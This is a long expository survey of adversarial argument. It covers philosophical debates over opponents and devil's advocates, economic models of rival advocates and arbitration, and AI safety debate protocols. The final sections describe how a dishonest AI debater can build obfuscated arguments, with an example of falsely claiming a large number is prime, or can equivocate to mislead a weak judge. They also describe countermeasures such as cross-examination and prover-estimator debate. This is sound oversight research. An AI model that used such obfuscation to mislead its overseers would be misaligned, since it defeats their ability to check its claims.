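Scott Aikin's 2017 version of minimal adversariality requires objections but not an opponent. People argue only for claims that somebody doubts or might doubt. Arguing for such a claim means dealing with the doubts, and somebody has to raise them, even if it is the arguer working alone. So argument always sets ideas against each other, whether or not the people involved are opponents.

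Hundleby's case of people pooling their reasons is also awkward for Aikin's premise, because if nobody has yet proposed an answer, there is nothing to doubt. Aikin could reply that the group's uncertainty is itself a doubt, but then his premise comes close to the true but rather empty claim that people argue only about things they haven't settled. Still, almost any real discussion will include some objections, so the exception matters more for defining argument than for organising a discussion.

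Casey offers an argument that doesn't need disagreement at all. He first sets aside rivalry over things that only one party can have. Two drivers who want the last parking space are rivals in this sense, but two people who want the truth are not, since one person's having a true belief doesn't stop the other from having it too. He then argues as follows:

1. An interaction is adversarial if one party tries to compel or frustrate the other.
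2. People have no direct control over what they believe.
3. Arguing is an attempt to change or strengthen someone's beliefs by giving reasons, and the reasons work independently of that person's will.
4. So arguing is adversarial.

In support of the second premise, Casey offers the reader an ice cream for believing that 5 + 4 = 11. Most people could say they believed it, but they couldn't actually believe it. He adds that changing a belief can harm us, since it may embarrass us, lose us friends and force us to revise other beliefs. Friends can cause such harm as easily as enemies. Casey's example is the fake accounts in the 2016 American presidential election, which strengthened views that people already held. Arguers can still consent to an argument, just as someone can agree to play chess and then lose pieces against their will.

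The comparison with chess shows what is wrong with Casey's argument. A chess player is trying to keep the pieces, so taking one frustrates the player. A patient who asks a doctor what a scan shows can't choose what to believe once she has seen it, but the doctor hasn't frustrated anything she was trying to do. Her new belief is independent of her will but not against it. Casey may be content to call the doctor an adversary, because he thinks adversariality is structural and needn't involve aggression. But a definition that covers doctors and teachers as well as opponents is too broad to establish what an opponent has to be. His argument is still a reason to be careful about changing people's minds, including the minds of people who agree with us.

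### Which of these claims conflict

Stevens and Cohen distinguish four senses of "adversarial" and three senses of "essential". A feature is *conceptually* essential if nothing without it would count as argument. It is *descriptively* essential if practically all real arguing involves it, and *normatively* essential if people need it to argue well. The table gives their conclusions.

| Sense of "adversarial" | Conceptually essential? | Descriptively essential? | Normatively essential? |
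|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude: arguing in order to win | No | Probably | No, though some wish to win is acceptable |
| Stance: taking a role set against another party's role | No | Yes | To some degree, given how people reason |
| Function: raising objections and hard questions | Undecided | Yes | Yes, given how people reason |
| Persuasive effect: reasons change beliefs that nobody fully controls | Yes | Yes | Yes, since arguing would be pointless if it never changed a mind |

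Many of the apparent disagreements disappear once the senses are kept separate. Moulton and Rooney object to the attitude, which Govier never defended. Casey's argument is about the persuasive effect, so he can agree with nearly everything Rooney says about winners and losers. He himself holds that nobody can win an argument in the sense of gaining something the other party loses.

Aikin and Hundleby disagree about whether an argument could contain no objections and still be an argument. The other real disagreement is about whether anyone should take the opponent's role. Some theorists think people argue better when one of them does, while others think everyone should share the work of criticism and nobody should have a side. This second disagreement is the one with practical consequences, because a teacher, a court or a committee has to decide whether to assign the roles.

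### Tasks instead of roles

Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby think people who argue need objections but not an opponent. In their view, the aim is to reach the best justified position. Somebody has to propose reasons, criticise them and revise the position in response, but any participant can do any of these things at any time. They call the division of labour "incidental" and want students to learn to argue as fellow inquirers.

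They are right that an objection has the same force whoever makes it. But their conclusion also depends on the premise that people will find the objection as reliably when this is everybody's job as when it is one person's. Stevens and Cohen (2018) reject that premise in *The Attraction of the Ideal has no Traction on the Real*. They use "adversarial stance" there to mean arguing to win, which they later call the attitude, so they go further than defending the roles alone and argue that someone who cares about the truth may sometimes do best by trying to win.

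One of Stevens and Cohen's examples is a couple arguing about who should walk the dog on a cold, wet night. One partner remembers that the other, who seems to have forgotten, chased a raccoon away from the rubbish the night before. A completely cooperative arguer would mention the raccoon and go for the leash. Stevens and Cohen don't think arguers always have a duty to do this. If the other partner regularly exploits such honesty to get out of chores, being so cooperative may even make the argument worse, because one partner argues for a single side while the other works on both, and that side gets most of the effort. They suggest a proportionately adversarial response.

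In other examples, an arguer has obligations from outside the argument. A defence lawyer who concludes that the client is guilty and gives the prosecutor incriminating arguments has wronged the client. Clients on trial can't be expected to inquire impartially into their own guilt either, so the court gives the tasks to different people. Separate roles also let everyone know who is partial. An audience can watch an advocate for tricks more easily than a supposed fellow inquirer who secretly wants one answer.

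Stevens and Cohen admit that roles can do harm. People slip into them automatically, and someone treated as an opponent tends to start behaving like one. Stevens and Cohen recommend taking the least adversarial role that suits the situation and changing it if trust grows.

Nearly all these arguments assume that the people arguing have a stake in the answer or that others have reason to distrust them. Stevens and Cohen accept that ideal arguers in ideal circumstances could share all the tasks, as Bailin and Battersby want. They later said they had overstated the difference, because Bailin and Battersby use devil's advocates in their own teaching exercises. So the two pairs mostly disagree about how often real people are disinterested enough to criticise their own side properly, which is an empirical question.

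### The angelic devil's advocate

Stevens and Cohen (2020) give a more general argument for the opponent's role. They start from Mercier and Sperber's account of biased reasoning, in which people notice evidence for what they already believe more readily than evidence against it. People are better at recognising someone else's good objection than at thinking of it themselves, and they reason harder when they expect to have to persuade a doubter. So they need someone else to look for their mistakes. But an opponent who wants them to be wrong may confuse or intimidate them, or make an objection that is persuasive but fallacious.

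Stevens and Cohen conclude that people need someone who takes the opponent's role for their benefit. They compare this to boxing, where a sparring partner's punch may feel the same as an opponent's in a match, but the sparring partner is on your side. They call such a person an *angelic devil's advocate*, someone who takes an adversarial stance with a cooperative attitude and has the skill to press an objection hard and the restraint to stop. The term "devil's advocate" comes from a Catholic office, established in 1587, whose holder argued against making a candidate a saint.

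Part of this argument is weaker than it looks. If people reason better because they expect objections, they need company that is likely to object, but no one person has to take the opponent's role. A research group whose members all criticise whatever is on the table might do just as well. Stevens and Cohen answer that in groups that already agree, members tend to pile up reasons for the shared view and nobody feels inclined to object, so someone may have to be told to. The argument is inconclusive for groups with real disagreement, and their claim that the stance is essential only "to some degree" seems about right.

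They also think that hardly anyone can play devil's advocate reliably, because people in the role tend to care either too little or too much. Reasoning is hard work, so someone with no interest in the outcome may make only a token effort. That can be worse than having no devil's advocate, since the proponent then believes that the claim has survived a serious test. A devil's advocate who does get involved starts to identify with the assigned side, because their own arguments are on show and losing would make them look foolish. Some people also enjoy contradicting others and keep going after the objection has served its purpose, which confuses the proponent.

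So the interest that makes a devil's advocate work hard is also liable to make them want to win. Critics of adversarial argument had raised a similar worry about opposing roles in general. Rooney thinks that minimal adversariality easily becomes hostile. Govier agrees that it can, and describes how difference can lead to competition, then to polarisation, and then to demonising the other side. But she replies that minimal adversariality can lead to hostility and still be distinct from it.

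That reply saves the distinction, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to assign an opponent. A doctor who prescribes a drug has to consider its side effects, even though the drug and its side effects are different things. Similarly, if giving people the stance usually brings on the attitude, anyone who assigns the role should take the attitude into account. Only evidence about people can settle how often this happens and how much harm it does. The philosophers in this dispute rely mostly on experience of seminars, courts and quarrels.

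### Two ideals that people can't live up to

Stevens and Cohen use the angelic devil's advocate to criticise two ideals. On the *dominant adversarial model*, a proponent and an opponent each argue as well as they can for one side, the rules keep them honest, and the stronger arguments survive. On the *completely cooperative model*, everyone inquires together and nobody has a side. Stevens and Cohen treat these models as the ends of a spectrum and acknowledge that few theorists hold either in its pure form. Their criticism comes from the philosopher Charles Mills, who warned against mistaking an account of how things ought to be for an approximate description of how they are.

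The adversarial model would work if both advocates argued their assigned sides in good faith. Since people seldom do, its defenders rely on rules, which people who want to win find ways to abuse. When courts require lawyers to disclose evidence, for example, some lawyers send so many documents that the other side's client can't afford to have anyone read them. Stevens and Cohen also point to unequal resources. Poor defendants lose criminal trials disproportionately often, and in American civil courts people without a lawyer lose more often than people who have one. People without lawyers may also have weaker cases on average, so the difference in outcomes could overstate the effect of representation. Even so, a contest between advocates favours the better argument only if the advocates are fairly evenly matched.

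Cooperative theories of argument have trouble with people who won't cooperate. According to one textbook on cooperative argument, readers ask about this problem most. The textbook answers with a story from Martin Luther King, who was driving with his brother at night when the oncoming drivers wouldn't dim their headlights. His brother wanted to dazzle the next one in return, and King told him that somebody had to have some sense. Stevens and Cohen find this unhelpful as advice about arguing, and the comparison does seem to fail. A driver who dims his own lights doesn't make anyone else's brighter, but an arguer who helps develop the other side's case and gets no help in return makes the discussion more lopsided.

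The cooperative model also doesn't solve the problem that made an opponent necessary, which is bias. Telling people to set their biases aside doesn't remove them, and a group that believes it has overcome them may stop looking for objections. Stevens and Cohen would have people choose their roles case by case, based on what is good for the argument as a whole. This is sensible but gives little guidance, as they more or less admit when they say that the ethics of argument can't be a set of rules to apply mechanically.

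### Imposing a role on someone else

Choosing a role affects the other person as well. Stevens (2019), in *The Roles We Make Others Take*, imagines telling a housemate that it's their turn to do the dishes because she walked the dog that morning. The housemate feels they have done more than their share all week but can't remember the details, and asks what she remembers. She can help them work it out, or she can press her own case and leave them to find theirs. If she presses her case, the housemate can't just carry on deliberating if they want the reasons on their side to get as much attention as hers. They have to become an advocate too.

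Some people can't argue assertively without being penalized. A worker who does so with a boss may come across as insubordinate. Other people have good reasons but need a patient conversation to put them into words. Women in many settings face the double bind that Hundleby described, and Stevens adds that a woman who loses an argument in this way may have to accept an unfair decision and may also give up a true belief. Her opponent may be worse off too, having missed reasons that were available.

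Cooperative roles can have the same effect. Someone with a lot at stake may be unable to help develop the case against themselves, and someone else may have promised not to. A leader whose position is under challenge may lose standing by appearing to concede. The harm comes from putting people in roles they can't fill, whether adversarial or cooperative, so Stevens doesn't conclude that everyone should deliberate together.

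She also denies that people always have a duty to choose the roles that would best bring out the reasons on all sides. Working out somebody else's case is tiring, and if arguing always required it, people who wanted to avoid the dishes might prefer to fight instead. She thinks arguers may normally put their effort into their own goals, but this freedom conflicts with the duty not to cause others unwarranted harm, because one person's choice can leave the other with a role they can't manage. The housemate could object to the way she is arguing, but that might strain the relationship more than the argument about the dishes.

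## Economic models of rival advocates and neutral investigators

Stevens and Cohen worried that a devil's advocate with nothing at stake would make only a token effort. Economists have a similar worry about anyone who gathers evidence for someone else. Searching takes work, and the person who wants the evidence usually can't see how hard the investigator searched, so the pay has to make searching worthwhile. In some models, paying two partisans who want opposite decisions is cheaper than paying one neutral investigator to investigate both sides.

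### Why a neutral investigator may stop halfway

The best-known argument for this comes from Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*. Tirole (1993) had already presented a simple version in *The Internal Organization of Government*, with energy policy as one example. A government can favour nuclear power, favour coal, or keep the status quo. Evidence may exist for either fuel, both, or neither. If evidence turns up for only one, the government favours that fuel. If it turns up for both or neither, the government keeps the status quo.

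Suppose that each search costs the investigator K in effort and finds evidence with probability 0.4. The investigator's pay can depend on the decision but not on the evidence, and the government pays w only if it leaves the status quo. An investigator who makes one search gets paid with probability 0.4. One who makes both gets paid when exactly one of them succeeds, which has probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The second search costs as much as the first but adds very little, because when it succeeds it may cancel what the first one found. Its expected value to the investigator is

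0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) × w = 0.08w.

The investigator makes the second search only if this is at least K, so w must be at least 12.5K. The government then pays 0.48 × 12.5K = 6K on average for work that costs 2K. Paying something for the status quo as well would only increase the government's expense, since an investigator who did nothing would collect that payment.

The problem gets worse as the investigator gets better at finding evidence. If each search succeeds with probability 0.6, one search moves the decision 60 percent of the time, but two searches move it only 48 percent. Tirole shows that once the probability exceeds one half, no payment based on the decision will get a lone investigator to look for evidence on both sides.

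The government could instead hire two advocates. One searches for evidence in favour of nuclear power and gets w only if the government favours nuclear power, and the other does the same for coal. The nuclear advocate wins if it finds evidence and its rival doesn't, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so w need only be K/0.24, or about 4.2K. Each advocate expects to earn K, which just covers the cost of searching. The government gets the same two searches for 2K instead of 6K.

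The saving comes from giving each person a stake in one side, not from hiring a second person. If the government gave two people one search each but paid both whenever it left the status quo, each search would still add only 0.08 to the searcher's chance of getting paid. Each would have to be paid 12.5K, and the government would pay 12K in total on average. An advocate never loses money by finding evidence, because if the rival has also found some, the advocate would have earned nothing anyway.

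This argument supports rewarding an opponent for winning, which goes further than assigning someone to object. Researchers have tried constant-sum rewards on AI critics, where one party's gain is the other's loss. The argument doesn't support those, because here neither advocate gets anything if the government keeps the status quo.

### What the saving depends on

The calculation assumes that the government can't pay directly for evidence. If it could, it could promise a single investigator K/0.4, or 2.5K, for each piece of evidence on either side. The investigator would make both searches and earn 2K on average, the same as the two advocates cost. Tirole thinks such contracts are often impractical because it is hard to describe in advance what will count as good evidence. Lawyers, for example, earn more for winning than for arguing well, and voters judge representatives by what they obtained.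 He admits to overstating this, since people close to a decision may remember who made a good case. The argument is also weaker for claims like the one about the median program, where a judge can recognise a counterexample by running it and could therefore pay for one.

*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in this line, finds that partisans are cheaper than impartial agents even when pay can depend on the information they provide. Presumably someone who already wants coal to win will do some of the searching without pay. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates don't need to favor a side beforehand, because their pay alone makes them partisan. A laboratory experiment in *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011) provides some evidence that the underlying incentive problem is real. People made an effort on both of two conflicting tasks less often when one person had both tasks than when two people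 had one each.

Beniers, Dur and Swank point out in *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) that the 1999 model also assumes that agents can neither forge nor conceal evidence. If forging cost nothing, either advocate could produce evidence whatever the truth was, and the government would learn nothing from it. If agents could conceal evidence, a lone investigator who found evidence on both sides could hide one piece and collect w. This would make the second search worth 0.24w instead of 0.08w, so the investigator would do both searches for about 2.7K on average. But in the 16 percent of cases where both searches succeed, the government would favour one fuel when it should keep the status quo.

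Rival advocates tend to err the other way. A nuclear advocate who happens to discover that nuclear power will be expensive will keep quiet. If the coal advocate has found nothing, the government then keeps the status quo even though the nuclear advocate knows a reason to change it. Tirole calls this "immobility". So when evidence is easy to hide, choosing between one investigator and two advocates partly means choosing between too much action and too little.

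An advocate can also lose its incentive to search partway through. Suppose there is time for two rounds of searching and the nuclear advocate finds evidence in the first. The coal advocate can then at best restore the status quo, which pays it nothing. To keep it searching, the government would have to pay it for the status quo too, but then an advocate might collect that payment without doing any work.

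Beniers and colleagues propose that the advocates search in turn, so that the government can write the later advocate's contract after seeing what the earlier one found. In the energy example, it would offer the coal advocate 2.5K for restoring the status quo if the nuclear advocate has found evidence, and 2.5K for a decision in favour of coal if not. This removes the overpayment, but the government must accept a slower decision or less searching. European budgets often work in this order, with a spending ministry making its case before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

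### When one interested party is enough

These models are about getting people to look for evidence, which is a separate problem from getting people who already have it to disclose it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided the decision maker can verify what they present. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated enough, and that it isn't generally sufficient if they are not.

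Suppose a company knows how its product scored on a safety test, from one to five, and can publish the score but can't fake it. A sophisticated buyer treats a missing score as a bad sign, so a company with a five publishes it. The best score anyone might still be hiding is then a four, so a company with a four also has reason to publish, to avoid looking worse than it is, and so on down the scale. The buyer learns the score without hearing from a competitor.

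The argument depends on the buyer knowing that the company has a score and which way the company wants to sway them. A naive buyer, who learns only what somebody shows them, would never learn of a low score. An opponent helps such a buyer, because any score that matters will favour one of the parties, and that party will show it. For this to work, the parties' interests must conflict, and each must have access to the facts that help it. Two companies whose products share a defect would both hide it, and a rival that never saw a test result can't reveal it.

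Escudé (2023) extends the case for relying on one party by studying a sender who gathers information in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport it. The receiver is as sceptical as possible about her claims and learns everything she discovered. She may not have discovered much, however, which is the problem that Dewatripont and Tirole wanted advocates to solve.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that adding senders can leave the receiver worse off when disclosing evidence is costly, because each sender may disclose less. A sender who expects someone else to inform the receiver gains less from doing it too. If hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, the same expectation can make senders more honest, because they gain less from hiding what may come out anyway. A second advocate is therefore more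 useful when hiding or falsifying evidence is costly than when disclosing it is.

### What silence tells an arbitrator

An arbitrator can investigate a dispute personally (the inquisitorial procedure) or ask the parties to make their cases (the adversarial procedure). *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1996; journal version 1998) found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

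A simplified case shows how this can happen. A customer says a contractor's work was faulty, and the arbitrator initially thinks faulty and sound work are equally likely. The contractor has proof of the truth with probability 0.9 and the customer with probability 0.5. Neither can forge proof, and each shows it only if it helps their own case. An arbitrator who investigates alone finds the truth with probability 0.7, the average of the two, and otherwise tosses a coin, so the decision is wrong 15 percent of the time.

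If the arbitrator asks the parties instead, and tosses a coin whenever both are silent, the error rate is still 15 percent. The arbitrator can do better by ruling against a contractor who shows nothing, because a contractor whose work was sound could probably prove it. The ruling is then wrong only when the work was sound and the contractor has no proof, which happens 5 percent of the time. This rule puts the burden of proof on the party more likely to have the proof.

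An arbitrator who gets this backwards and rules against the customer whenever both parties are silent is wrong 25 percent of the time, which is much worse than not consulting the parties at all. If each party had proof with probability 0.7, silence would carry no information and the two procedures would do equally well.

In the 1997 version of the paper, Shin also found that improving a party's information has increasing marginal returns, while improving the arbitrator's information does not. In the example, raising the customer's chance of having proof from 0.5 to 0.9 would not reduce the error rate, but any increase beyond 0.9 would.

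### Wasted effort and unequal resources

In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) use a model to compare a court that relies on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side with a neutral inquirer who averages all the evidence. They find that neither is always better, so Shin's comparison doesn't settle which procedure courts should use.

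Suppose experts' estimates of some damage are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and the true figure is $50,000. Each side pays for nine estimates and shows the court only the one that best supports its case, hiding the other eight. The plaintiff's chosen estimate averages $90,000 and the defendant's averages $10,000, so a court that takes the midpoint is right on average. The midpoint is also slightly more precise than the average of all eighteen estimates. But if most estimates cluster near the truth and a few are far off, averaging all eighteen does better, because the parties will show the court the ones that are far off.

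The result also depends on both sides being able to afford the same number of estimates. If the defendant can pay for only one, it will be $50,000 on average, and splitting the difference gives $70,000. A judge who knew how many estimates each side had commissioned could correct for this, but neither side has much reason to tell the judge. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials cost society less for any given level of justice. They add that an inquisitorial system may still be better because the state controls all spending on investigation, while in adversarial trials that spending depends mainly on what each person can afford.

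### Why speaking in turn can help

Even fully informed debaters who can't lie may mislead a judge who has time to hear only part of what they know. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked which rules of debate work best when the judge's time is limited in this way. In one of their examples, two friends argue over which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel that day, and both friends have all the reports. The judge wants to choose the channel that most of the reports favour, but can hear only two of them.

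Each report can go either way, so there are 32 possible combinations, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many lead to the wrong verdict under the best rule of each kind. If only the friend who prefers channel A speaks, the best rule requires two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or both Thursday's and Friday's. A friend with three favourable reports can always meet this requirement, but a friend with only two can also meet it in four combinations, and the verdict is then wrong. If both friends speak simultaneously, with one report each, the best rule gives five wrong verdicts on average, so adding an opponent makes the judge worse off in this case.

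If they speak in turn, the minimum falls to three. One rule that achieves it is as follows.

| Channel A's defender cites | Channel B's defender wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

This seemingly arbitrary rule makes each opening argument imply a second claim. Only Tuesday's report can answer Monday's, so a debater who cites Monday's is in effect claiming that Tuesday's also supports their side, and the opponent can expose that claim if it is false. An opponent who speaks at the same time can't choose a reply to fit the opening argument.

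People seem to interpret replies in a similar way. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report was the better answer to Tuesday's, about 69 percent chose Wednesday's, although both were equally informative. A debater who skips Wednesday's report appears to admit that it favours the other side.

The advantage over a single speaker is only one combination in 32, and it depends on the judge using a rule that nobody would naturally think of. For a similar debate about five capital cities, Glazer and Rubinstein considered rules that mention only whether a city is in the Far East. The best such rule for debaters who speak in turn leads to seven mistakes, while requiring a single speaker to give two examples from the same group leads to only four. Glazer and Rubinstein say they aren't offering a general theory of debates.

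They also describe a debate that always gives the correct result. Channel A's defender names three days and claims that their reports favour A, without showing any of them. Channel B's defender wins by producing one of those three reports that favours B. If A really has three favourable reports, its defender can name those and B's defender has no reply. If A has two or fewer, any list of three contains a false entry, which B's defender can expose. This works even though the first debater can lie and the judge reads at most one report. But B's defender must have all the reports. If the one that exposes the lie is missing, the judge can't distinguish the false list from an honest one.

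## What complexity theory proves about debate before a weak judge

In Glazer and Rubinstein's last debate, the judge read one report out of five and always reached the right verdict, because an opponent who knew all five could point to a false one. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, shows that if the debaters are perfect, a judge can settle questions that nobody could work through in the lifetime of the universe. Real debaters aren't perfect, and since 2020 much of the theory has been about how much an opponent with limited computing power can still help a judge.

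### A board game with a debater on each side

Suppose a board game ends after at most 80 moves, with about ten legal moves in each position, and the proponent claims that White can force a win. This means White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. The game can go in about 10^80 ways, too many for any judge to check.

The debaters can test the claim by playing the game once, with the proponent choosing White's moves and the opponent choosing Black's. The judge checks that all 80 moves were legal and looks at the final position, counting a draw as a failure for White. If White can force a win, a proponent who plays perfectly will win whatever the opponent does. If White can't, an opponent who plays perfectly can always prevent it. So when both debaters play perfectly, the judge gets the right answer from a single game.

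Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their judge can be any procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Doubling the length might multiply the work by four or eight. The work of searching every possible game grows much faster, since each extra move multiplies it by ten. With perfect debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook theorem shows how to restate any such problem as a game with alternating moves.

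A judge working alone can decide only the problems in P, the ones solvable in polynomial time. If an adviser supplies a solution for the judge to check, the judge can decide the problems in NP, which include puzzles like sudoku that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each further exchange with an opponent extends the range of problems again, and if the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide the problems in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nearly all complexity theorists believe it.

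The proponent's moves supply the "there is a move" parts of the claim, and the opponent's supply the "for every reply" parts. One reply can stand in for all possible replies only if it is the best one. If the opponent blunders, the proponent may win even though the claim is false, just as a careless player can lose one of Lorenzen's games despite having a winning strategy. The proof therefore depends on how well the opponent plays, whatever the opponent's motive.

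Rewarding the opponent for winning is one way to get good replies. It gives the opponent no reason to play weakly against White, and it worked for AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. But the theorem assumes best play and doesn't show that any reward will produce it.

The reward also has a drawback. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then says that Hawaii would be better, she should lose, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. This rule keeps the debate short by limiting it to a single line of argument. The hope is that a well-trained Alice would have said Hawaii in the first place.

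### Splitting a long calculation

Debaters can turn a long calculation into a game by repeatedly splitting it. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 78,499, with 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,961 above. The total is wrong, so at least one of the two parts is wrong. The opponent challenges the upper count, the proponent splits it in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

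The same method works for a simulation with a million steps. The proponent describes the state halfway through, the opponent says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about one step. This version requires a simulation without randomness.

The opponent's job is much harder than the judge's. To choose the right half, it has to know how many primes each half contains. An opponent who knew only that the total was 78,498 would know that the claim was false, but not which half contained the error. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy and don't expect AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

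### Cross-examination

Debaters can also be evasive, saying something ambiguous early on and later claiming to have meant whatever is most convenient. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that a team at OpenAI worked on such problems in the second half of 2019 and proposed cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to.

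Suppose the proponent of the median program says that it returns "the middle entry". This is correct for lists of odd length. If the debate turns to lists of even length, the proponent can say it only meant the entry just past the halfway point. A copy of the proponent that is asked what "middle" means, without being told which lists are in dispute, has to commit to one meaning. If its answer conflicts with what the proponent says later, the opponent can show the judge both. This is easy with an AI debater because it only requires running the same model again without the later messages.

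In theoretical work, cross-examination lets a judge rely on an argument too long for anyone to write down. Copies of the proponent that can't communicate will contradict each other unless they all describe the same argument, so the proponent has to stick to one version even though the judge sees only a few lines of it. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have checkable proofs of up to exponential length.

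When the proponent *can* write down the whole argument, cross-examination is simple. The proponent writes out every step, the opponent points to one it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when debaters have limited computing power. They found that in debates about physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps, and so few bad ones, that the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

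For example, let N be the product of two different primes, each about 300 digits long. A fast test shows that N isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. The dishonest proponent claims that N is prime. It divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. If the opponent guesses, the proponent splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones and the opponent has to guess again, so the opponent would need to guess correctly about 300 times in a row.

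The opponent could instead argue that the fast test is reliable. But that argument is also long, and the dishonest debater can reply that it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge now has two long arguments, each with a critic who says it is wrong but can't say where. The judge will accept obfuscated falsehoods by accepting every argument in which nobody can locate a flaw, and will reject long arguments that are true by rejecting every argument that somebody says has a hidden flaw.

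Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof of the test. They found nothing similar that would help the judge in the physics debates. To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a statement that would probably be true if its answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if its answer were wrong. It then argues that the statement is true and supports the answer, and repeats this many times. By the end it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two for comparison. Each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a step to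 side with the honest debater.

They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater could have verified step by step. Human experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something without being able to justify that confidence to a layperson step by step, because it rests on concepts and intuitions they learned from experience. A stronger reward for winning wouldn't help an opponent in this position, because it is already trying as hard as it can and the flaw is too hard to find.

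### Writing the whole argument out

One solution is to allow only arguments whose flaws an honest opponent can always find. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the proponent writes out every step of an argument so that a person could check each one. The opponent redoes the steps, which takes about as much computing as doing the task itself, and points to any that are wrong. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In the factoring example, the proponent would have to show, for every candidate factor, that it doesn't divide N. That list would be too long to fit in the debate, so the proponent can't make the obfuscated argument.

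Steps in the argument may depend on human judgement, which the theory treats as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The debaters predict what people would say, and the judge asks actual people only about the disputed step. Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The proponent follows a written plan and explains every decision. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent disputes this, raters look only at that study. The proponent wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

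Since raters disagree, the theorem also requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to their answers. If the probability of each answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion may change by at most K times ε. The number of human answers needed then depends on K but not on the length of the argument. For K = 1, the published protocol has the judge estimate a probability to within about 1/600, which takes roughly 20 million human answers for one disputed step. Constants this large usually come from keeping a proof simple, so a practical version would presumably need far fewer answers.

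The requirement to write everything out is harder to relax. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could follow is too long for the system to produce. Ideally, debaters would use the short version as a guide and expand only the disputed part, but that requires splitting the argument into subclaims, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

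### An opponent who gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting but change the opponent's job. The opponent, whom they call the estimator, no longer has to say which subclaim is false. It gives a probability for each one, and the proponent, or prover, has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. The debate goes as follows:

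1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too low, too high or about right, and lists a few subclaims that together settle the matter.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction that the prover bet on, the prover gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
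5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 begin again with the estimator's probability for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the new probability.

Each round is zero-sum, with higher stakes than the last. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's probability.

A prover might falsely claim that N is prime. The estimator has run the fast test, so it gives the claim a probability of zero. The prover then lists ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 90 percent and adds that exactly one is false. Together, these estimates still imply that N isn't prime, so the prover has no inconsistency to exploit. If the estimator had treated the ten subclaims as independent, its estimates would have implied a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 percent,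 that N is prime, and the prover could have exploited the inconsistency with its original estimate of zero.

The prover now has to choose a range. To keep things short, suppose the judge can check a whole range at once. If the prover bets that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. To do better, it would have to know something about where the factor is. So the estimator loses nothing on average by being ignorant, as long as the prover is equally ignorant.

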